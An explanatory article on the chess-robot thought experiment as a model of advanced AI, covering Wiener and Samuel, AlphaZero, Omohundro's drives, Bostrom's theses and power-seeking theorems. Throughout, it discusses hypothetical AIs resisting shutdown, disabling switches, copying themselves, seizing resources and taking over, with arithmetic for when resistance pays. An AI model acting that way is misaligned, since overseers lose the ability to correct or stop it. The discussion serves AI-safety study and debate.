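# Game-playing superintelligence as a model of advanced AI

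## The chess robot and the first dispute about it

The chess-playing superintelligence is a thought experiment about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The imagined machine plans and reasons far better than people, and it has a single trivial aim, usually to win at chess. Some researchers use the thought experiment to argue that a machine with a harmless aim can still be dangerous. Others answer that it reveals little about real AI systems because they are too unlike the imagined machine.

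The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) began a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He answered that such a robot would be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". Omohundro (2016) condensed the reason in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writing that a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay switched on because it can't play while it is off. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic, but that adults at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

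Much of this dispute is older than the robot. In 1960, two men who had thought hard about learning machines argued it in the journal *Science*, with checkers as their subject.

### Wiener and Samuel

Arthur Samuel worked at IBM and spent his spare time on programs that learn. In 1959, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reported that in eight or ten hours of playing time a computer could learn to play checkers better than its programmer. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but did not tell it how much each one mattered.

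Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a program which beats its own programmer, as Samuel's did, has already escaped his fully effective control. Many people believed that a machine must always remain under its maker's control because nothing can come out of it that nobody has put into it, and Wiener thought Samuel's program refuted them. He worried about people using the same technique for something that matters, though he did not think the checkers player itself was dangerous. A learning program adjusts its own strategy, so its designer loses track of how it reaches its conclusions, and it works faster than people can follow. Together, these make it hard to foresee harmful consequences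 "outside the frame of the strategy of the game" in time to step in.

Wiener's main example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The programmers would have to use a war game, with rules that define victory. If those rules fail to match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything its owners care about, including national survival. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Sungook Hong (2004) gives background that made this sound less fanciful then than it might now. A president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they passed the point of no return, but with missiles he had only a few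 minutes to decide and no way to call them back.

Wiener also gave a peacetime example, a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The war machine and the bottle factory don't defend themselves; they do harm because somebody gave them the wrong purpose and nobody noticed in time to switch them off. The chess robot may have exactly the purpose its owner intended, which is to win at chess, and the harm comes from how it pursues that purpose. Its owner also knows when to switch it off, but the robot interferes. Wiener came closest to describing this danger when he wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He did not say by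 what steps intelligence would make a machine less subservient, and Omohundro later tried to supply them.

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also set. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

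In Samuel's checkers program, for example, one term in the scoring formula measured the advantage in pieces. Samuel set the sign of that term himself, and so decided what the program would try to do. He noted that with the sign reversed, it would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

Wiener granted part of this. One can say that the designer built all the machine's unexpected intelligence into it, Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, but it does not follow that the designer foresaw the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them he should have had no difficulty in winning, and for a considerable period he lost rather consistently. (He was no expert at checkers, and with some instruction and practice he later got the better of his program again.)

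So the two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel was right about where a program's purposes come from, but Wiener was asking whether the person who supplies a purpose can tell what will follow from it. On that question, Samuel's reply is less reassuring than he seems to have thought. The chess robot's intention to stay switched on would be one of what he called "subsidiary intentions", because it derives from the intention to win. To exclude it, he would have to add that programmers can foresee everything their rules will lead to, and his own defeats at checkers are evidence against that.

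Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on an older paper of Wiener's, described Wiener's late concern with automation as an almost paranoid obsession and his fears as "largely unjustified". This seems a fair judgment of the twenty years between the two papers, but it is weaker as a reply to Wiener's argument. Wiener was concerned with machines that learn their own strategies and act on them at speed in important matters, and the computers of 1981 mostly did not do this.

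### How a game program works

How much a programmer can foresee depends on what is inside the program. A game program starts from the current position and works out the legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies, then its own replies to those, and so on. The moves and positions it can consider this way form a branching tree, called its search space. For any interesting game, the tree is far too large to search to the end. Samuel estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would involve around 10^40 choices of move.

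A program must therefore stop early and estimate. Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead, further when captures were pending, and then scored the resulting positions. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces, with a king counting for one and a half ordinary men. The program then worked backwards through the tree using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the program will always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth +50 and −20, and another allows replies worth +4 and −3. The opponent would choose the −20 reply to the first move and the −3 reply to the second, so the program plays the second.

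For half a century the strongest chess programs were refinements of this design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish, a leading open-source program, that won a computer championship in 2016. This version scored positions by features that people had devised, including piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It combined these scores with a very fast search that discarded branches that could not affect the choice of move. A reader of the code can see how such a program defines a good position.

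AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in that 2017 paper, has no such list. It consists of a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters) and a search procedure. The network takes in a position *s* and outputs a probability for each possible move, written *p*, and a number *v*, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then explores many short continuations from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability in *p*, have led to good values so far, or have rarely been tried. The share of the search spent on each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually a better guide than *p*.

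Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides. When a game ends, the rules of chess settle the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters θ so as to reduce this quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The second is large when its initial estimates of the best moves differ from the search's results. The third discourages extreme parameter values. The formula has no terms for queens, pawns or the safety of the king. The improved network then plays the next games, which provide better data for the next adjustment.

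Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They trained AlphaZero on chess for about nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The same method won 91.2% of its games of shogi (Japanese chess) against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its games of Go against DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo Zero.

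The word "general" in that title applies to the training method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged this limitation in their announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), writing that systems which master one skill often fail when the task changes even slightly. AlphaZero can also consider only moves on a board, and some critics, including Responsible Intelligent Systems in *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), conclude that the goal of such a program has no meaning anywhere else.

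AlphaZero does bear on the dispute of 1960, though. DeepMind's programmers specified the rules of chess, the scoring of results and the method of learning, and AlphaZero learned to protect its king without being told to. Silver and colleagues also found that it sacrificed pieces early in a game for a much later advantage, which chess programs did not usually do. Samuel could still say that all of this derives from rules that people wrote, but those people had to study the finished games to find out what the subsidiary intentions were.

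### Goals, utility, policy and reward

The argument about the chess robot depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its situation. Its policy is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to choose an action in each situation. AlphaZero's policy is its network and search together.

Reward is the score that training uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game. Games suit this kind of training unusually well because, as Wiener noted, everyone can tell whether a game has been won, even when a player is very unsure how to win it. He contrasted this with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where no player could learn a successful policy because the Queen keeps changing the rules and success has no fixed meaning.

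A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. An agent usually doesn't know which outcome its action will lead to, so it averages these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome, to get the action's expected utility. Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1. A risky move that wins 60% of the time and loses 40% has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A cautious move that wins 30% of the time and otherwise draws has an expected utility of 0.3, so the player prefers the cautious move. If the player valued a loss at 0, the same as a draw, it would prefer the risky one.

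The choice of utility function matters even more for the chess robot. In a November 2007 talk, given the same month he posted *The Basic AI Drives* online, Omohundro (2007) suggested that a chess machine's utility might be the number of games it wins in the future. That includes every game the machine might ever play, and it wins none of them while switched off, whereas AlphaZero's reward covers one game at a time. Omohundro also observed, in the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that if a robot's utility is the number on its internal counter of victories, it can skip the chess and simply raise the number. He thought that designers could avoid this by defining utility in terms of what happens in the world.

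Reward and utility are different even when their numerical values are the same. People use reward to train an agent, while a utility function describes what the trained agent prefers. Training with a given reward does not necessarily produce an agent whose preferences match that reward exactly.

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Samuel drew a similar distinction in 1959. Winning was his program's "final goal", and a lead in pieces was an intermediate goal that showed it was making progress. AlphaZero usually keeps its pieces, which is an instrumental goal, but gives them up when losing them helps it win. The chess robot's resistance to being unplugged is supposed to be a goal of the same type. The robot would protect itself as a chess player protects a rook, only as long as doing so helped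 it win. It is still disputed whether an instrumental goal of this sort can concern anything off the board.

### Three things a meaningful model could be

People who ask whether the chess robot is a meaningful model of advanced AI may be asking quite different questions, and evidence that settles one can be irrelevant to another.

The chess robot can serve as what mathematicians call an existence proof against the belief that a harmless goal guarantees a harmless machine. A single coherent case is enough to refute that belief, however unlikely it is that anyone will build the machine. Wiener described this use of a model when he sketched a method by which machines could reproduce themselves. He claimed only that the method would work, and expressly denied that living things reproduce that way. But if a machine with a chess goal could never have a reason to care about its switch, the chess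 robot is incoherent and fails even as an existence proof.

A more ambitious claim is that the example isolates a mechanism that also works in real systems. This is the ordinary use of a toy model, which is deliberately simple, and it is why Samuel studied checkers. He wrote that a game removes many of the complications of a real-life problem, and he expected the principles of learning he found there to apply to many other situations. AlphaZero shows that he was right. Wiener's war game isolates the mismatch between a scoring rule and what people really want, which can also arise in a bottle factory, without a war or an opponent. For the chess robot, the mechanism is the step from a final goal to instrumental goals such as staying switched on. Any toy model may leave out a complication that would stop the mechanism in practice, so somebody has to look for the same step in systems that people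 actually build.

The strongest claim is that the example predicts what real systems will do. Supporting it requires knowing how developers train their systems, what goals the systems end up with, what they can do in the world, and how often the relevant situations arise. The chess robot example provides none of this information. Omohundro nevertheless stated his conclusion as a prediction about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". Samuel was also judging predictions when he remarked in 1981 that the fears had proved largely unjustified. Twenty years without trouble are some evidence against a prediction of trouble, though only for machines like those of the time, but they are not evidence against the claim that a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous.

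## Why a simple goal could make a powerful machine dangerous

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives a chess robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. He then works out what else a rational machine with no other goal would do. His argument doesn't require the robot to feel hatred, ambition or a fear of death.

### From chess wins to bank robbery

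Omohundro argues that a robot whose only goal is to win games would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win while unplugged. This undermines roboticists' reassurance to nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. If a roboticist seems likely to keep trying, the robot's utility function scores a plan that stops him permanently above one that stops him once. Most people would immediately reject killing him, but the robot has no reason to, because nothing in its utility function counts against killing.

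The same reasoning applies to damage and theft. The robot would benefit from hardening its body, keeping its data in several places and learning to recognise deception. It would also benefit from copying itself, because the copies could play chess too and losing any one of them would matter less. Omohundro still expects each copy to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that software that can easily duplicate itself has little need to preserve any particular body or copy, as long as something with its goal carries on.

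Playing better chess also takes computing power, and Omohundro adds that the robot could spend money on chess books and tutors. If the robot's only goal is to play chess well, nothing in that goal rules out breaking into computers for the computing power or robbing banks for the money.

Finally, the robot would resist changes to its goal. If its owner wanted to change its utility function so that it played checkers as well, the robot would evaluate the change with its current utility function, which gives no credit for checkers, and find that it would play less chess. Bostrom (2003) had made the same point in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not choose to become unfriendly, just as someone who really cares about you wants to go on caring about you. Omohundro allows some exceptions. A very poor system might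 accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed and lose them all.

All this assumes that the machine chooses by expected utility. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro gave a reason from economics to expect that it would. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by his own standards. He argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such faults, if the repair took little enough effort, until it behaved much like the rational agent of economic theory. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them.

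Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives", by which he means they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that nobody says people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most people file them.

### The arithmetic of a shutdown

A small calculation shows where the motive comes from. A robot's utility is the number of games it will win. It wins 90 games a day and has 1,000 days of service left, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off permanently tonight. The robot can accept that risk, or it can give up one day of play to remove it, perhaps by disabling the switch.

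Accept the risk: 0.5 × 1,000 × 90 = 45,000 expected wins

Prevent the shutdown: 999 × 90 = 89,910 wins

The robot gives up 90 games and nearly doubles its expected total, though its utility function gives no credit for survival itself.

The result does not depend much on the exact numbers. If the robot has *n* days left and the chance of shutdown is *p*, spending a day on prevention increases the expected number of games whenever *p* × *n* is greater than 1. With 1,000 days left, a 1% risk is more than enough to make prevention worthwhile. With two days left and a 50% risk, either choice gives an expected 90 games, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over the other.

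Now take a robot that cares only about the game on the board. A win is worth 1 and anything else 0. It has a 90% chance of winning, and the game will be over by the afternoon. Its expected utility is 0.9 whether or not the owner switches it off tonight. If it left the board to disable the switch it would forfeit the game and get 0. So it plays on, and this remains true however intelligent it is. (If the owner reached for the switch in the middle of the game, the robot would have a motive to stop him, but only until the last move.)

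The first robot's choice also depends on how good it is at resisting. Suppose the owner is certain to switch it off after a failed attempt. If the attempt has a 40% chance of success, it yields an expected 0.4 × 89,910 = 35,964 wins, which is less than the 45,000 from accepting the risk, so the robot leaves the switch alone. At 60% the expected number rises to 53,946 and the robot makes the attempt, although its goal hasn't changed. This is why people who accept the argument are little reassured by the good behaviour of weak machines. Bostrom describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

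### What the robot must have

The two robots differ only in what they value, but the calculation also depends on several assumed properties that they share. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of these properties a real machine would lack.

The robot's goal must be about the world. It has to value actually winning games, tomorrow and next year, and not just choosing a good move in whatever position someone gives it. A program that only values choosing good moves has no unmet goal when nobody gives it a position.

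The machine must also look far enough ahead. Bostrom's account of self-preservation starts with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". In the calculation, a smaller risk requires a longer horizon, from more than two days for a 50% risk to more than a thousand days for a risk of one in a thousand.

The robot also needs a model of the world that includes itself. It has to represent that there is a switch, that the switch stops a certain computer, and that this computer chooses its moves. Many devices that control something in the world have no such model. A thermostat may regulate the temperature of a real house for decades, but it would never act to prevent someone from unplugging it. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a thermostat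 whose thermometer has stuck at 67°F. It keeps running the heater because it has no mechanism for predicting what heating should do or detecting that the prediction has failed.

The robot must also have some way to act outside the game. An arm or a network connection would be enough. Bostrom suggested that even exchanging text with its handlers might be enough, because a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade them to let it out.

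Omohundro's definition of a drive adds the condition that nothing in the goal outweighs the motive. If the robot's utility function deducted 50,000 wins for obstructing its owner, the robot would accept the risk of shutdown, because preventing it would be worth only 39,910 wins. Omohundro favours adding terms of this kind, as well as laws and enforcement for machines, similar to those that restrain human sociopaths. But he doubts that simple prohibitions will hold. In the 2008 talk, he imagined a system that is designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code, and so builds a second agent to run the changed code for it.

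The calculation does not show how many possible goals would lead to the same choice. Omohundro thought almost any simple goal would, except odd ones such as turning oneself off. Others have since tried to settle the question with theorems about power-seeking.

### Paperclips and the wish for certainty

Bostrom's own example has become better known than the chess robot. In the 2003 paper, he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to alter this goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not qualify because it was clever only at chess.

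In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the machine's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This goal leads more directly to gathering resources than winning at chess does. Extra matter helps a chess player only indirectly, through computers or tutors, and at some point may hardly help at all. A paperclip maximiser can turn any suitable matter, including the matter in people, into more paperclips.

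In 2012 Bostrom separated the two ideas that the story combines. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

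He also says the second thesis is weaker in some circumstances. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn them into anything useful, may not find them worth gathering. Rivals of equal power may already have taken the available resources. The extreme case, in which a machine expands through space without limit, assumes an agent with very advanced technology and no serious opponents.

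Giving the machine a goal it can finish may not avoid these dangers. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. A test, with repairs if needed, that raises this to 99.9% adds 0.009 to its expected utility. The next test, which raises it to 99.99%, adds 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if the agent cares about nothing else, it keeps testing and acquiring resources to test with.

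The argument depends heavily on the condition that the agent has nothing better to do. If each test reduced the agent's utility by even 0.001, it would run the first and skip the second. Bostrom himself says that the agent continues only if doing so has no relevant drawback and no other action has a higher expected utility. The footnote therefore shows that an agent with a finite goal may keep going indefinitely, but not that it usually will.

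The reply also has less force against the robot that cares about a single game. Checking is useful to the paperclip maker because it can replace a bad clip. Once a game of chess is over, the robot can't change the result, and Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that, in the standard models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision. While the game is going on, however, the robot might have reason to want more resources. If more computing power would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 95%, and it had some way to seize that power, its goal could still cause trouble, even if the game lasted only an afternoon.

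In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a broader version of Bostrom's reply. They argue that a real AI would probably have many preferences, and that just one that is never fully satisfied would give it a use for all the remaining resources. Even a superintelligence that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend energy making extra sure of the colour and defending the car against anyone who might paint it blue. (The car, unlike a finished game, can always change.) They add that an AI content with a few solar systems would still start by using up the Earth.

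Others are less pessimistic about preferences that have a limit. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences will take few resources to satisfy, and that developers who refuse to satisfy them needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Bostrom's footnote does not rule this out, because an agent with something to lose by fighting is in a different position from the paperclip maker, which has nothing better to do.

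### Stockfish as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, use the chess program Stockfish to explain what they mean by a machine "wanting" something. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of their book, quotes them as saying that when Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win". They make no claim about feelings, and explain in the supplement to the book's third chapter that "wanting" means reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change.

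MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, describes how persistently the chess engine Stockfish tries to win. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy, finds a new plan at once if an opponent spoils the old one, and prepares for difficulties that have not yet arisen. MIRI's researchers argue that any AI able to carry out long and complicated projects, in a world that keeps upsetting plans, will need the same persistence. They give the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To that AI, a person who gets in its way, tries to shut it down or tries to change its goal is an obstacle, just as a wall would be.

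Yudkowsky and Soares think training produces this persistence without anyone asking for it, because persistence helps a system succeed. In the book, they write that a mind that "is being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". They compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. Both can make the usual journey, but only the second can find a way between two new places. Training that rewards success over a wide enough range of tasks should therefore favour systems that model the world and search for plans.

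*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects to describing machines as wanting things. It argues that a computer follows simple instructions, and that being unable to predict the result is not evidence of desires. If an AI's behaviour seems to have a goal, that is a property of its training. This is close to what Samuel told Wiener in 1960, and it has a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the whole argument, because knowing that a machine's resistance comes from its training doesn't help an owner who can't switch it off.

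But this definition also limits what can be inferred from Stockfish. If wanting consists only of behaviour, Stockfish wants nothing beyond the chessboard, because all its behaviour takes place there. It has never acted to prevent its own shutdown. Inferring from Stockfish that an advanced AI would resist shutdown requires the further claim that long projects in the real world demand the same persistence, which chess can illustrate but can't establish.

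The essay *Chess bots do not have goals* criticised *The Problem* for its use of chess. In the discussion below the essay, a MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that the chess examples "are just existence proofs", meant to answer people who say that AI will never outdo humans at a cognitive task or never pursue one end through a long series of steps. The employee said they had never heard a colleague claim that a chess program would become dangerous if optimised enough. On this view, chess programs do pursue goals but are safe because they can do so little. One could list all their possible outputs in advance and check that none would kill anybody, which nobody can do for a general system.

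In 2008, Omohundro said that a carelessly designed chess robot "will resist being turned off" and will try to break into other machines and copy itself. He was describing an imaginary robot that meets all the conditions above, whereas the MIRI employee was describing existing programs that meet almost none of them. The two statements are compatible, but it is easy to mistake Stockfish's persistence for evidence that the imaginary robot would behave as Omohundro said. Stockfish shows that a machine can pursue a goal relentlessly and with superhuman skill. Thearithmetic supports a separate point, that a harmless goal might lead such a machine to do harm.

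### The complaint that the examples are silly

Many people find these stories hard to take seriously, including some who would like to. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Jeff Kaufman (2017) wrote that people who doubted the risk often asked him for an example, but that he had never seen one to which he could say "yes, I see how that could happen". The examples, he wrote, "just seem kind of silly". Besides the paperclips and the digits of pi, he collected one about an AI that develops a cancer drug with a hidden timer, which kills its users before they can grow old enough to get cancer. In another, a machine for practising handwriting called Turry exterminates humanity and covers the Earth with stacks of notes reading "We love our customers". Kaufman complained that critics could always ask why anyone would build such a thing, or why nobody would take some obvious precaution, which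 made them less willing to engage, and he asked whether anyone had a better example.

The examples are deliberately silly. Omohundro says that he picked chess because it is simple to understand and seems harmless. The entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A reader might blame the harm on a goal like winning a war, but would not blame it on a goal like playing chess.

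This is a good defence of the examples as existence proofs, and Kaufman partly grants it when he remarks that Bostrom probably never meant the paperclip story to be realistic. But Kaufman was asking how a disaster could come about, and an example chosen for its improbability is poorly suited to that question. According to the LessWrong entry, many readers also took the story to be about people who give a machine a foolish instruction, which may have made things worse by inviting the question of why anyone would. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a machine that people tried to give some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to them.

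Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers the kind of example Kaufman wanted, or at least a much longer one. Three chapters follow an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus found the story engaging but objected to many of its assumptions. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI through years of plague. Critics of the paperclip maximiser ask why anyone would build it, whereas Kraus could point to places in Sable's story where somebody might have stopped it.

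## What mathematical models and small simulated worlds add

The shutdown arithmetic covered one goal at a time, and the story of Sable covered one imagined course of events. Omohundro and Bostrom claim more broadly that agents with a great many different goals would protect themselves and gather resources. Several researchers have tried to prove claims of this kind. A proof is useful even to readers who doubt its conclusion, because the researchers have to write down their assumptions, and anyone can then see which ones the conclusion depends on.

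### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI, models the gathering of resources. Its universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total utility.

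Suppose people live in one region and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that it gives every state of that region the same utility. Whether the agent leaves the region alone depends on whether there is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may need resources at the start but later returns them with something extra, such as building solar panels. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. If a cheap lunch in the people's region would supply the resources for a plan that yields more than *u* elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is because a plan that leaves the region alone yields at most *u* elsewhere, and the agent's utility from the people's region is the same under every plan.

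The result extends to an agent that cares a little about what happens in the people's region. If the best and worst states of that region differ in utility by Δ*u*, the agent still takes the resources whenever they make possible a plan worth more than *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere. For example, a chess robot might be able to win 1,000 games with the electricity it has and 1,300 if it also takes a nearby town's. It takes the electricity if the difference between the best and worst fate for the town is worth 200 games to it, but the theorem no longer guarantees this if the difference is worth 400.

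Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give an example small enough to check by hand. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but weights some regions more than others. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it gives the people's region no weight, and other regions have enough 0s to turn into 1s, it burns nearly the whole region for energy. Giving the region some weight doesn't protect it either. If two 0s were left there, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1, so an optimal plan leaves at most one 0. In both cases, people who liked their region as it was would lose it.

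The authors say that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is more useful for answering particular objections. Its agent trades only while trade yields more than force, which answers some critics who had said that powerful machines would trade with people instead of robbing them. Others had said that a machine would have no reason to bother with our resources because space contains so many. Since the agent can take both, these critics would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields.

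The result depends mostly on the assumptions that the agent is nearly indifferent to the people's region and that it can take resources there for a net gain. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a result like this is about how an agent trades one value off against another, and that it adds little to familiar discussions of such trade-offs. This seems fair, since the theorem doesn't determine how large Δ*u* would be in a real machine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge two further limits. Their agent can work out the best plan however long that would take, and it stands outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule, for example that it loses all its useful actions when some region enters a certain state. We can therefore learn little from the model about the chess robot and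 its switch.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, made shutdown central to his analysis. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count (at γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts as 0.25). An optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted reward. When γ is very close to 1, rewards collected briefly along the way hardly affect this total, which depends mostly on where the agent ends up.

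Suppose an optimal agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, which the agent can never leave and which might represent being switched off. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three end states. We don't know the agent's reward function, so we draw a reward for each end state at random, independently and from the same range. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so the agent goes right three times in four, even though its reward function has no term for survival or keeping options open.

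The argument also works without drawing the rewards at random. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest number is on the right. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and compare how many rearrangements favour each option.

The best-known example in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The example keeps the rules of movement, leaves out the usual score, and starts at a moment when going left means immediate death. Death leads to a single "game over" state, whereas a player who goes another way can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them are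 nothing like the game's usual score.

For a dead end like this, the theorem requires little more than one other state in which the agent could remain for ever. It then guarantees that avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. Turner and his supervisor Prasad Tadepalli improved the bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They proved that the share is at least three-quarters in an example with three alternatives, and suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. Comparing two larger sets of outcomes requires stricter conditions. One set must contain a copy of the other, meaning a part that matches it once some states are relabelled, and neither set may overlap with the agent's remaining options.

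Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking the best reward the agent could go on to get from a given state and averaging this over many reward functions. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 in the dead end and 3/4 at the junction with three exits. The definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In one small example from the paper, the move that gives the agent more power is best for only a third of random reward functions.

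The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that agents with optimal policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. It also states that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI will seek power.

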